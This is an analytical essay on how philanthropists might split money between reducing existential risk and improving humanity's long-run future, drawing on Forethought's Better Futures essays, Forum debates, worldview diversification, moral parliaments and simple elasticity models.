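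Nobody has measured how much a dollar improves the prospects for survival or for flourishing. MacAskill and Trammell use two rough substitutes, how neglected each problem is and how tractable it is (how much progress extra effort would bring). Forethought guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival, counting both money and skilled labour. The spending estimates in the previous section fit this guess, since survival gets about 22 times as much money.

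MacAskill and Trammell expect the gap to last because people badly want to stay alive. The US government values a statistical life at around $10 million, so cutting everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 a person, or more than $3 trillion across the American population. The government won't spend that much, but a frightening accident could prompt it to spend part of that sum. Hardly anyone would pay to ensure that people thousands of years from now avoid a subtle moral mistake.

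Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was less sure that fear would lead people to fund survival work. Shah noted that people spend more on their local sports team than on research into ageing, although ageing kills nearly everyone who lives long enough. MacAskill answered that people will pay a great deal to avoid dying in the next ten years. David Mathers, another commenter, made what seems the better objection, that a risk can stay high even if everyone is sensible, because a company that holds back may only let a less careful rival go first. Survival work could then remain short of money and political support however frightened people were.

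However, Forethought guesses that flourishing work is 10 to 100 times less tractable than survival work, and calls this its least certain number. AI safety took many years to become a working field, and if a field for flourishing takes as long, its results may come after superintelligence has arrived. MacAskill and Trammell think flourishing work looks better if human-level AI is at least three years away. They also remember when AI safety looked hopeless, with almost nowhere to work or donate, and suggest copying how it grew, by starting on small versions of the problem. For instance, governments will soon have to decide who owns the minerals in an asteroid, and may later apply the same rules to star systems.

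They conclude that neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel out. Taken literally, this would make a dollar spent on flourishing about 100 times as good as one spent on survival, because the problem is about 100 times as large. But they claim only that the two aims are of comparable priority, and MacAskill says he doesn't put flourishing first because of doubts about tractability. The caution is justified. With a scale of 100 and a spending gap of 22, flourishing work would have to be more than 2,200 times less tractable than survival work for survival to come out ahead. We can't rule that out, because nobody has yet shown that any grant changed F.

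The comparison would matter less if most projects served both aims equally. In *jackva's quick takes*, jackva saw little point in a week of public debate about the question, partly because few interventions predictably serve one aim more than the other. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grants suggest otherwise, since about three-quarters of the money went to organisations that mainly serve one aim, though their effects on S and F may overlap more than their topics do.

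### The argument that a near-best future is unlikely by default

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) defines a "near-best" future as one with at least 90 percent of the value of the best feasible future. It concedes that if survival made such a future very likely, there would be more to gain from ensuring survival than from improving the future that follows. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, argue from five premises that survival does not make a near-best future very likely.

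1. One serious moral mistake can cost most of the future's value.
2. On most plausible moral views, only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best.
3. A society that isn't aiming for that range will probably miss it.
4. Most people with power won't come to agree on the right values and act on them.
5. Bargaining between people with different values will make up only part of the loss.

MacAskill puts F at 5 to 10 percent on this basis. He had put it below 1 percent in an earlier book, but raised the estimate because of the arguments for agreement and bargaining.

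History supports the first premise. For thousands of years most people lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or punished people with great cruelty, and often even the victims didn't see these things as wrong. Rich and peaceful societies could make equally bad mistakes. If people own digital minds the way they now own software, most future beings might live far worse lives than they could have. But if digital minds can vote, they may soon outnumber human voters and control every decision, which would be a disaster if human values are important in some distinctive way. How good a future is may also depend on which theory of wellbeing is right. A world of machines in constant bliss would be nearly ideal if only pleasant experience matters, but nearly worthless if a good life also needs friendship, knowledge and freedom.

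Moorhouse and MacAskill show how one failure can do so much damage by modeling the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, each averages 0.5, but their product averages only 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.03. The 99.99th-percentile future has a value of about 0.64, so F is roughly 5 percent.

The match with MacAskill's estimate is a coincidence, because the number of factors is arbitrary. Three factors would give an F of 14 percent, and ten would give 0.9 percent. F also depends on whether the factors are independent. If a society that handles one question well handles all five equally well, F rises to about 17 percent. The model shows how a future that goes well in most respects could still fall far short of the best, but it isn't evidence for any particular F.

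Brobin (2026), in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, thinks MacAskill understates the implications, because with hundreds of factors the average future might have only 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one. Work on flourishing would then take priority even if it were extremely intractable. That conclusion doesn't follow in the SF model, which measures value against the best feasible future, taken to be the one at the 99.99th percentile. With a hundred factors, that future is also worth almost nothing, and the average is about 10 percent of it. With two hundred, the average is worth more than that future, so the scale stops working.

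### Views on which value has a low ceiling

The second premise is easiest to accept for someone who thinks value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Using all the galaxies wouldn't be enough to achieve most of that value, because the best uses of matter and energy are probably far better than ordinary good ones.

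MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people at any one time, with no war and very little animal suffering. If value has no ceiling, a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, could be better than having this utopia for certain. Many people will find this absurd. A natural response is that value has a ceiling and the utopia is already close to it. They examine three versions of this view.

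- The ceiling applies to the universe as a whole. The universe probably contains many other civilisations, so humanity can add only a little to the total. Over such a short stretch, even a curve that levels off is nearly straight, and in practice the view behaves as if there were no ceiling.
- The ceiling applies to humanity's contribution, with good and bad things counted separately. Good things then soon reach their limit, but bad things keep counting. In a civilisation spread across 10²² stars, one star's worth of bad things would be enough to lose half the value.
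- The ceiling applies to humanity's contribution after subtracting the bad from the good. On this view a near-best future really is easy to reach.

They think the last version has strange results. If good and bad exactly balanced across millions of galaxies, adding one happy solar system would turn a future no better than extinction into a near-best one. The view may also favour extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a good one whose value is capped.

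These are good objections to particular formulas, but a funder may be more confident that the common-sense utopia is nearly as good as things get than that any formula is right. The funder could reasonably keep that judgement while looking for a better formula. In one example, the views with a ceiling give the utopia a score of 0.8. If survival reliably led to this utopia, F would be 0.8, and with S also at 0.8 the two problems would be the same size. Survival would then probably deserve most of the money, unless flourishing were neglected enough to make up for being less tractable.

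A funder unsure which moral view is right can average across them, but the result depends on how it puts them on a common scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious plan with an ambitious one. The cautious plan has a 90 percent chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5 percent chance of a near-best future and a 5 percent chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70 percent chance of a near-best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia. If the funder treats the step from extinction to the best future as equally large on every view, the cautious plan wins easily. If the scale depends on how widely each view's scores vary, the cautious plan wins narrowly. If the funder compares the views in pairs and matches them where they seem to agree, the ambitious plan wins. No one has shown which method is right, so moral uncertainty doesn't clearly favour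 either aim.

### Views on which surviving societies would converge

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, yet aircraft are common. If most surviving societies worked out what was best and pursued it, F would be high even on the most demanding moral view.

Optimists can point to wide agreement about health, wealth and freedom, and to moral progress on slavery and civil rights. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that people mostly agree on things useful for many purposes, and may disagree more once they have enough of them and must choose what to do with them. We also judge past moral change by the values it gave us, so it naturally looks like progress. Greater wealth doesn't reliably make people more generous, either. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which at a 5 percent return earns $800 billion a year, and they give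 away around $50 billion, or 6 percent of that income.

Their main argument works whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may be so strange that people who learn them won't want to act on them. If there aren't, people who start with different values and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Brobin points out that this assumes people would find any moral truths through reflection, and thinks the essay should defend that assumption. Another section is about whether later generations, or AI systems, will settle these matters without our help.

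A very good future may not require full agreement about what is good. A majority with ordinary tastes could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and leave the other galaxies to a minority with more demanding ideals, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider bargains like this the most likely route to a very good future. But bargaining also allows threats, such as one party threatening to mistreat animals unless someone who cares about them gives up resources. Bargains are also less useful when both sides want the same galaxies for different purposes.

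In *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous blogger who works for Forethought, puts the chance of a near-best future at about 10 percent and, in a simple example, assumes that all other surviving futures are 1 percent as good. If near-best futures count as 1, F is about 0.11. With S at 0.8, convergence would have to raise the chance of a near-best future from 10 percent to about 80 percent before survival became the larger problem. Flourishing therefore stays ahead on scale even with moderate optimism about future people's values.

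Brobin bases practical advice on how confident people are that the future will converge on the right values. Those who are almost certain it will should work on survival, those who are almost certain it won't should try to make their own values prevail, and those in between should encourage reflection. The advice for pessimists is dangerous because people with opposite values could all follow it.

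### The case for putting survival first

There is a strong reason to put survival first as long as surviving societies remain free to change, because a disappointing society can still improve after avoiding extinction. The reason is weaker if a surviving society could lock in bad values for millions of years, since that would be as permanent as extinction.

Even human extinction may not end everything of value. MacAskill and Trammell, in Forethought's supplement, think it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation if only humans died out. They also think there is about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nothing from Earth did. These are guesses about events that may be hundreds of millions of years away, and they don't cover a takeover by AI that spreads through space and blocks any later civilisation. These guesses may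 still be a reason to care somewhat more about AI than about pandemics.

It is also easier to see what would help prevent extinction than what would help the future flourish. Bentham's Bulldog compares people working on flourishing to cavemen trying to steer the distant future, whose deliberate efforts would have made no difference. Preventing extinction mostly avoids this problem because extinction is permanent. Flourishing work needs a similarly lasting effect, which is possible only if some kind of lock-in is near. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is reasonably likely, since powerful AI could enforce a leader's plans indefinitely and the first groups to settle space may keep what they take.

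Funders can often tell whether a survival grant will raise or lower the chance of survival, if it has any effect. The effects of flourishing work are harder to predict. In the discussion that Forethought hosted, JackM argued that flourishing is the more robust aim, since survival is only good if the future is. The future might not be good if wild animals go on living bad lives in huge numbers, or if people create digital minds that suffer. West replied that specific projects are much harder to judge than the aim. For example, rights for digital minds might protect them from harm, but could also cause humans to lose control of the future almost immediately.

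MacAskill accepted that particular flourishing projects might not be robust, and elsewhere in the same discussion he was also uncertain about how power should be distributed. He strongly leans towards spreading it widely, but described himself as torn because, if value depends on many things going right together, a single decision-maker has some chance of getting everything right, and this might be better than a guaranteed mediocre future. A funder that can't tell whether concentrated power is good or bad for F will struggle to choose grants, though most would have ample moral reasons to oppose a dictatorship anyway.

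### When S and F depend on each other

Multiplying S by F can hide a connection between them. Forethought gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and an F of 19 percent, while a badly run one has a 38 percent risk and an F of 1 percent. The averages are a 20 percent risk and an F of 10 percent, as in MacAskill's illustration.

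If a grant prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95 percent chance that it saves the badly run world, because 38 of every 40 such catastrophes would have happened there. The expected value of the rescued future is 0.95 × 1 percent plus 0.05 × 19 percent, or 1.9 percent. Survival work is then about a fifth as valuable as it first appeared.

The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the assumption that dangerous worlds are usually bad in other ways. Larks, another Forum commenter, doubted this because competition between companies and countries, which makes AI more dangerous, has also produced much of humanity's progress. A world that only just survives might therefore turn out very well. MacAskill replied that competition may not bring the same benefits after advanced AI, when every society could have the best technology.

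West thought the risk depends mostly on technical facts, such as how hard alignment is, which have little to do with how good the future would be. MacAskill answered that if survival depended on one funder's grant, everyone else must have failed to act, which suggests a badly run world. That seems plausible if the grant paid for a cheap and obvious safeguard that governments neglected, but much less so if it paid for a scientific discovery that even a careful society might have missed. Applying the same fivefold discount to all survival work would therefore be far too crude.

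Survival work can also raise F directly. David Denkenberger, who works on preparing for global disasters, argued that the greatest long-term benefit of this preparation may be better values after a disaster. He reasoned that countries that know how to feed everyone after a nuclear war have less reason to fight over food, which makes a global dictatorship less likely. MacAskill agreed that preventing a nuclear war would help, because the war could destroy many leading democracies, but he wanted to see the argument for preparedness spelled out. If Denkenberger is right, some grants that count as survival work in this comparison do much of their good by raising F.

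### Objections from April 2026

In April 2026 the Forum featured the essays again, and Tremlett (2026), in *Better Futures Highlight Week*, invited readers to put questions to Moorhouse. Earlier that month Brobin had published his criticisms, the most important of which was about futures worse than extinction. In the multiplication model every factor is above zero, so no future can have negative value. But people might spread animal suffering through space or mistreat digital minds on a vast scale, and if such futures are likely enough, increasing humanity's power could do harm.

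Moorhouse replied in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they considered them very unlikely. He also warned against treating a future with a very low score as empty, since it could contain far more joy and freedom than the world has ever had.

The omission greatly affects the numbers. Suppose nine in ten surviving futures score 0.12, and the tenth scores −1, making it as bad as the best feasible future is good. F is then 0.9 × 0.12 − 0.1 = 0.008, instead of the 0.12 it would be without the bad future. One percentage point of F would be worth 100 times as much as one point of S. If the bad future were slightly more likely, F would be negative and raising S would do harm. A funder who takes this possibility seriously has a strong reason to support work to prevent futures full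 of suffering, but a weaker reason to fund flourishing work in general, because a project that makes good futures slightly better might do nothing to prevent the terrible ones.

Brobin also doubted that anyone can predict the effects of acting now. A space treaty might lock in worse rules than superintelligent AI would help us write later, and spreading democracy could do harm if it led to a rush to settle space. Moorhouse agreed that binding treaties probably wouldn't hold, but thought some policies on space don't depend on them. More generally, he thought long-term effects were worth weighing whenever someone can explain how a decision would cause them. This is a reasonable standard for choosing projects, but such an explanation is much weaker than evidence that a project will work.

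Another reader, whom Moorhouse addressed as Rafael, accepted that near-best futures are a narrow target but asked why anyone should aim at one. According to the essays, we will probably miss it, so Rafael suggested it might be wiser to improve society steadily and settle for a very good future that is fairly easy to reach. Moorhouse was sympathetic. He said he wouldn't favour giving one group all the power in the hope that it chose well, and that even the plan with the highest expected value may not be the right thing to do. He hoped the two approaches would mostly lead to the same projects, since preventing a concentration of power seems good under both. Rafael pointed to the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who wrote about cases in which the nearest improvement leads away from the ideal.

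## Deciding whether to concentrate the money or spread it

Whether the aim that looks better should get all the money depends mostly on how large the gift is compared with the field that receives it.

### Why a small donor should pick one aim

The economist Steven Landsburg argued in *Giving your all* (1997) that people who care only about the recipients of their gifts should give everything to one charity, as long as the gifts are small compared with the charity's budget. Suppose a donor has $10,000 and thinks the next dollar does twice as much good in flourishing work as in survival work. Flourishing work gets about $55 million a year, so the whole gift would increase its funding by less than 0.02 percent. The donor's last dollar would still do about twice as much good there as in survival work, so splitting the gift evenly would do a quarter less good than giving it all to flourishing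 work.

If a donor gives x to survival and y to flourishing, with marginal returns m and n, the gift does about mx + ny of good. Since x + y is fixed, the total is highest when all the money goes to the aim with the larger marginal return. This holds even if the donor is unsure which aim is better, because m and n are already averages over the possibilities the donor considers.

Landsburg's example is a donor who plans to give to CARE, an aid organisation, and the American Cancer Society. If a stranger's gift to CARE wouldn't lead the donor to skip CARE, then the donor's own earlier gift is no reason to switch to the American Cancer Society. Landsburg suspected that people often split their gifts because it feels good.

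The argument can go wrong when many donors reason alike. In *Dialogue on Donation Splitting*, a conversation between Eric and JP, Eric imagines 1,000 donors with $1,000 each. They agree that charity A is better than charity B, but A will run short of good uses for money, so the best division of their $1 million is $700,000 to A and $300,000 to B. If every donor picks A, B gets nothing. The donors could each split their gifts 70 to 30, or they could watch a running total and give to whichever charity needs the money more at the time. JP answers that a donor who can predict what the others will do should still give everything to the charity where the gift does the most good.

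JP also doubted that small donors could meet a whole cause's funding needs, which makes splitting money between causes harder to justify than splitting it between charities. Flourishing work is small enough to be an exception. If 500 employees of an AI company read the same essays and each gave it $200,000 a year, they would nearly triple the field's funding.

### When spreading does more good

A large funder uses up the best opportunities as it gives, so it should give to the aim with the higher marginal return until the two returns are equal, then divide the rest to keep them equal. The same rule gives the best split for the whole field, treated as one funder.

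In *Worldview Diversification (2016)*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, guessed that once a funder was giving tens of millions of dollars a year to a cause such as AI risk, giving ten times as much would do only about twice as much good. He imagined ten options, one of them five times as good as each of the others. Suppose a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good in the best option and 1 unit in each of the other nine. Spreading the money evenly then does 14 units of good, while putting it all into the best option only doubles that option's good to 10.

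If Karnofsky's guess held at every level of spending, the ideal split would give the best option about 53 percent of the money and the others about 5 percent each, for a total of 15.7 units. If the best option were more than nine times as good as the others, giving it all the money would beat an even split. Karnofsky accepted that the case for spreading fails when one option is better by orders of magnitude.

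In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, MacAskill and Trammell also favour a diversified portfolio. They point out that maximising S × F rarely means maximising S or F alone. But the multiplication is only a weak reason to fund both aims. Raising S from 0.80 to 0.81 makes any given improvement in F only about 1 percent more valuable, which is far too little to change which aim a funder should prefer. The case for spreading the money rests almost entirely on diminishing returns within each field.

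### A formula for the field's best split

An elasticity is the percentage by which a result changes when spending on it rises by one percent. If S has constant elasticity a and F has constant elasticity b, we can find the best split in four steps.

1. Let the field spend x on survival and y on flourishing, out of a total budget B. Then S = c·xᵃ and F = k·yᵇ, where c and k are constants.
2. In the SF model, V = S × F, so V = c·k·xᵃ·yᵇ.
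3. One more dollar raises V by a fraction a/x if it goes to survival, and by b/y if it goes to flourishing.
4. At the best split these are equal. Then x/y = a/b, and survival's share of the budget is a/(a + b).

If a is 0.02 and b is 0.01, for example, survival should get two-thirds of the field's money, whatever the total.

The formula holds only for budgets fairly close to the present one. If S were 0.8 and its elasticity 0.2, roughly tripling the spending would make survival certain, and spending more would push the probability above 1, which is impossible. The formula also sets S or F to zero when nobody spends anything on it, although humanity might well survive without any philanthropy. Because of this assumption, it always gives each aim some money, so the result is not evidence that both aims deserve it.

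Constant elasticities this small also imply that returns diminish steeply. Spending ten times as much cuts the marginal return to about a tenth, compared with about a fifth on Karnofsky's guess. If flourishing gets a twentieth of the money that survival gets, the formula multiplies its marginal return by about 20 to account for neglect, while Karnofsky's guess would multiply it by about 8. A funder who thinks returns diminish more slowly should therefore put less weight on how little money flourishing work gets.

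### The split between $2 billion and $0.1 billion

Suppose other funders already spend $2 billion a year on survival and $0.1 billion on flourishing, somewhat more than the estimates for 2026. A new funder adds $0.5 billion, bringing the total to $2.6 billion. Let a be 0.02, so that doubling survival spending would raise S from 0.8 to about 0.811.

If b is 0.01, the best split gives two-thirds of the field's money, or $1.73 billion, to survival. Survival already has more than that, so the newcomer should give all $500 million to flourishing, which would still be about $270 million short of its share.

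If b is 0.001, survival's best share is 95.2 percent, or $2.476 billion. The newcomer should then give $476 million to survival and about $24 million to flourishing. This matches the existing funders' split, which was already correct because a is 20 times b and they spend 20 times as much on survival as on flourishing.

| Elasticity of F (b) | To flourishing | To survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 or less | $0 | $500 million |
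| 0.001 | $24 million | $476 million |
| 0.002 | $136 million | $364 million |
| 0.004 | $333 million | $167 million |
| 0.006 or more | $500 million | $0 |

As b rises 7.5-fold, the share of the newcomer's money that should go to flourishing rises from nothing to everything. Forethought guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than survival, which is a wider range than that. Recommending 40 percent for flourishing rather than 30 percent requires knowing that b is 0.0026 rather than 0.0021. If F is 10 percent, doubling the flourishing budget would raise it to 10.018 percent with the higher b and 10.015 percent with the lower one, a difference no study could detect.

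The value of a is just as uncertain, and it depends on how likely survival already is. Suppose that doubling the money for survival work removes about 5 percent of whatever risk remains. When the risk is 20 percent, a is about 0.02. When the risk is 5 percent, a is about 0.004 because there is less risk to remove. With b still at 0.001, the newcomer should then give about $400 million to flourishing instead of $24 million. Two funders who agree completely about what grants achieve could still choose nearly opposite splits because one is more worried about catastrophe.

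A funder may find it easier to judge whether the current split is too heavy on one side than to find the ideal split. If survival gets 20 times as much money as flourishing, the next dollar does more good in flourishing when a is less than 20 times b. The funder still has to guess whether a is below that threshold, but that guess is enough to decide where a modest budget should go.

### Giving each worldview its own budget

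Instead of using a formula like this, Coefficient Giving practises worldview diversification, which means dividing a budget among several sets of moral and factual assumptions rather than acting only on the most likely one. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four: one that favours measurable gains in health and wellbeing, one focused on global catastrophic risks, one on scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. None of the four is about improving the long-run future if humanity survives, so a funder could follow the policy without funding that work.

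Coefficient Giving puts most weight on the argument that some worldviews are incommensurable, meaning that what they value can't be compared on a common scale. If so, no calculation can rank them, and a funder has to divide its money by how credible it finds each one. Coefficient Giving accepts that dividing its money this way won't do the most good by any single standard. It thinks smaller donors, and those with strong convictions, can reasonably pick one area.

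Karnofsky also appealed to fairness. If people with different values had to agree on how to use money before knowing which of them would be rich, they might agree that anyone who ends up vastly richer than the rest will put some money into the causes the others care about. If spending ten times as much only doubles the good done, the rich person loses at most about half of what they could have achieved by their own standards, while the others gain a great deal by theirs. This principle is attractive for someone with billions of dollars, but it depends on returns diminishing that steeply, and nobody has made the agreement.

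Keeping separate budgets is relevant to only part of the disagreement over survival and flourishing. Whether flourishing work is tractable and whether surviving societies would converge on good values are mostly questions of fact. A funder unsure about them should average over the possibilities and act on the result. Separate budgets make more sense for questions of value, such as whether value has a low upper limit or whether people alive today count for more than those who might live later.

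*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere, 2023) showed that fixed budgets can waste money by every worldview's standards. Suppose a funder gives $50 million to each aim every year. In the first year, another $1 million for survival would buy 3 units of progress, while the last $1 million spent on flourishing buys 1. In the second year, the reverse is true. If the funder moves $1 million from flourishing to survival in the first year and moves it back in the second, each aim gains 3 units in one year and loses 1 in the other, with no increase in total spending.

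The swap gives more of both, so being unable to compare them is no reason to refuse it. As remedies, Sempere considers letting the worldviews trade, or estimating the value of progress in each area and equalising marginal returns across areas and years. Sempere prefers estimation, because a negotiated exchange rate could depend on which side bargains harder, but concedes that such estimates are still very rudimentary for work on the far future.

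Open Philanthropy had partly anticipated the problem in a 2018 post that Sempere quotes. It proposed that when one worldview offers a huge and unusual opportunity, the others should give up a modest amount of ordinary good to fund it. Sempere found this inelegant, but the rule would capture the largest gains from trade without precise estimates. A funder with separate budgets for survival and flourishing could adopt the same rule, or lend money from one budget to the other between years.

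Worldview diversification is a reasonable policy for a large funder with real moral doubts, but the funder must still judge the size of each budget, such as whether flourishing should get 5 percent or 50 percent. At one point Open Philanthropy expected to recommend about 10 percent of its capital for "straightforward charity", mainly the charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends, but it had not decided most of the other shares.

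### What a moral parliament would decide

Some philosophers have tried to make the choice more systematic by imagining a parliament that decides how to spend the money. Each moral outlook has delegates in proportion to how likely the funder thinks it is to be right. The decision depends heavily on the parliament's rules, as a small example shows.

Suppose a funder is torn between three outlooks, which score a dollar spent on each aim as follows.

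| Outlook | Funder's confidence | Survival | Flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value has a low ceiling | 40% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Value has no ceiling | 35% | 1 | 8 |
| Only people alive today count | 25% | 1 | 0 |

- Under the rule called My Favourite Theory, the funder follows the outlook it finds likeliest. That is the first, so all the money goes to survival.
- To maximise expected choiceworthiness, the funder averages the scores, weighted by confidence. Survival gets 1 and flourishing gets 3, so all the money goes to flourishing.
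- In a moral marketplace, each outlook spends its own share of the budget. Survival gets 65 percent and flourishing 35 percent.

The second result also depends on how the scores are scaled. If each outlook's preferred option counts as 1, no outlook can dominate just because its scores are larger. Survival then averages 0.69 and flourishing 0.55, so all the money goes to survival instead.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, found similar disagreement with its Moral Parliament Tool, which compares 19 hypothetical projects. Its researchers filled the parliament with moral views roughly in line with a 2019 survey of effective altruists, about two-thirds of whom called themselves utilitarians. They used it to divide money among nine projects in global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk. The method called My Favourite Theory put the money into reducing catastrophic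 risks. Averaging the scores favoured AI and shrimp welfare, and ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare. Approval voting, the marketplace and a version of the marketplace with bargaining spread the money widely.

The factual assumptions entered into the tool mattered as much as the moral ones. One project, the Cassandra Fund, would raise public awareness of existential threats to get safety laws passed. It did badly under all three methods the researchers tried, but when they made its potential benefit ten times larger, it won under two of them.

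Many funders find it natural to divide their money among moral theories in proportion to how much they believe each one. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, observe that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, but that no earlier account of moral uncertainty supported it. They develop one that does, based on bargaining. In another paper, Lloyd proposes treating each theory as the owner of a share of the funder's resources, which it can spend, trade or commit by contract. Trade would deal with Sempere's objection, but not with the worry that the result depends on bargaining power.

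Rethink Priorities now uses a related model to distribute real money. According to the organization's *Methodology*, the model scores each charitable fund under every worldview and combines the results using six methods, because the researchers aren't sure which method is right. It then allocates an assumed $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score each time it receives money. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund our first distribution round* reports that a first round distributed more than $700,000.

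Rethink Priorities' tool is probably the closest existing one to what a funder would need, but it can't settle the choice between survival and flourishing because it compares funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk, with no category for flourishing. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that reasonable changes to uncertain inputs can noticeably shift the allocation. One such input is a 40 percent cut to the estimated benefit of work outside AI, made to allow for disruption by AI. A staff member settled on that figure after informally asking several people, though the exact number mattered little in this case. When a commenter objected that 46 percent of the money was going to animal welfare, Rethink Priorities replied that even a 90 percent cut wouldn't move much more to AI, partly because long shots are unattractive under cautious worldviews whatever the alternatives.

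Moral uncertainty therefore justifies spreading the money only for funders who think each moral outlook deserves a share in its own right. Funders who want to do the most good on average may put everything into one aim, even if they are deeply unsure which outlook is right.

### Risk aversion and the comparison with investing

People often defend spreading money by comparing it to an investment portfolio. Investors diversify because a loss usually hurts them more than an equal gain helps. A couple who double their retirement savings will live more comfortably, but if they lose those savings they may have to sell their home. Karnofsky argued that a philanthropist doesn't face this problem, since failing to do any good carries no penalty comparable to bankruptcy. If a second project would save as many lives as the first, a funder has no reason to value those lives less because the first succeeded.

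Survival and flourishing grants are also poor hedges for each other. A hedge should do well when the other investment does badly, but flourishing grants do good only if humanity survives, so both kinds of grant fail in a catastrophe. If S is 0.8, even a perfect flourishing grant has a 20 percent chance of being wasted, and the funder can't reduce that chance by moving more money into flourishing.

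Some funders are averse to risk anyway, and how this affects the split depends on what they want to avoid. Rethink Priorities has studied three kinds of risk aversion.

Someone who most wants to avoid the worst outcomes has a reason to concentrate money on the grants that prevent them. If the worst realistic outcome is extinction, those grants are for survival work. If it is a future full of suffering, they are for the part of flourishing work that tries to prevent such futures.

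Someone who dislikes unknown probabilities will usually lean towards funding work on survival, because researchers have forecasts of extinction risk, even if they disagree about them. Nobody has comparable forecasts of how a policy on AI character or space would change F.

The third kind, aversion to making no difference, is the most likely to favour spreading, because a funder who backs both aims is less likely to achieve nothing. But it is hard to see why this should matter to anyone except the funder. If two funders each back one aim, the world gets the same work as if both had split their money, but each funder is more likely to achieve nothing.

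A funder might still want protection against a bad guess. The table shows how much different splits of the newcomer's $500 million would raise V if b were equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.001.

| To flourishing | To survival | Gain in V if b is 0.01 | Gain in V if b is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $0 | 1.81% | 0.18% |
| $461 million | $39 million | 1.78% | 0.21% |
| $250 million | $250 million | 1.50% | 0.36% |
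| $24 million | $476 million | 0.64% | 0.45% |

The second row has the highest average, because a funder maximising expected value should act on the average of the two elasticities, 0.0055. Being unsure about b therefore doesn't lead to an even split. However, an even split gives up less than 7 percent of the average gain, and in both cases it achieves at least 80 percent of what the funder could have achieved by knowing b in advance. That loss could be worth accepting if trustees would abandon the whole programme after an embarrassing mistake. The formula assumes steeply diminishing returns, and the even split would give up more if returns diminished more slowly.

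A funder can spread money over many projects without splitting it between the two aims. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Cari Tuna, who chairs Coefficient Giving, says that many of its bets will fail, but that one success as large as the research behind the birth control pill would make the whole portfolio extraordinary. Rethink Priorities notes that a grant may be too risky alone but acceptable as part of a package. A funder can get most of the benefit of spreading risk by making many independent grants within one aim. It would get much less of that benefit from funding twenty groups that all depend on the same government passing the same law.

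### What a small first stake can teach

A funder who prefers one aim may still want to put a little into the other to learn whether it should change its mind. Based on the elasticities, if the newcomer could find out whether b is 0.01 or 0.001 before allocating its $500 million, it could spend about $100 million on the answer and still do as much good on average as it would without knowing.

That is an upper limit, because no pilot programme could reveal b. A few years of flourishing grants might show whether capable people apply, AI companies adopt the ideas or a government takes up a proposal, but they can't show how much any of this improves the future centuries from now. A first stake is most useful for learning how the field works and how much money it can use, which is still worth knowing before a funder commits hundreds of millions of dollars.

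A funder can sometimes learn as much from research as from making grants. Sempere guessed that much better estimates of relative value would cost Open Philanthropy less than $10 million, compared with a fortune of tens of billions. Open Philanthropy had said it was willing to spend significant sums studying the merits of its worldviews.

Spreading the money also has practical benefits. Karnofsky expected his views to change over ten years and wanted staff who already knew several fields, so that Open Philanthropy could expand quickly in whichever looked best. For example, Tuna and Moskovitz began funding AI safety in 2015, when the field was small and the risks seemed speculative to most people. Tuna has said she changed her mind about the urgency because she watched the evidence accumulate and trusted the colleagues closest to it. A funder with no staff in the field would have lacked those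 colleagues and their experience when AI progress sped up.

Funders can also use learning as an excuse for delay. Coefficient Giving identified lead poisoning as a possible focus in 2019 but held back, partly to wait for more data. Tuna regrets the delay because lead does irreversible damage to children. A funder who makes small grants for flourishing should decide in advance what result would lead it to give more, and by when.

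The information argument supports a small stake, perhaps a few percent of the budget, and it weakens as other funders learn the same things. For example, if Longview publishes the results of its digital minds grants, a new funder can learn from them without paying for a second set of experiments.

### Displacement between funders

All these calculations assume that other funders won't change their giving in response. But a grant from one funder may lead another to give less to the same purpose. This is called displacement, or "funging" among effective altruists.

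Suppose a donor gives $10 million to a safety lab, and another funder responds by giving the lab $6 million less. The lab gains only $4 million, and the value of the other $6 million depends on where that funder sends it. If it goes to an equally good lab, nothing is lost. If it goes to something the donor thinks is a tenth as valuable, the $10 million grant does only as much good as $4.6 million would have done at the lab. A $10 million flourishing grant that displaced no other funding would then be the better choice, even if each dollar did only half as much good as a dollar at the lab.

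Small donors face the same problem when a large fund tops up several organisations to a target level. Their choice among those organisations then matters less, as one of the speakers in *Dialogue on Donation Splitting* agreed, because the fund will adjust its own grants to compensate. But it still matters whether they support something the fund would never pay for, such as Forethought's work, which Good Ventures may never fund.

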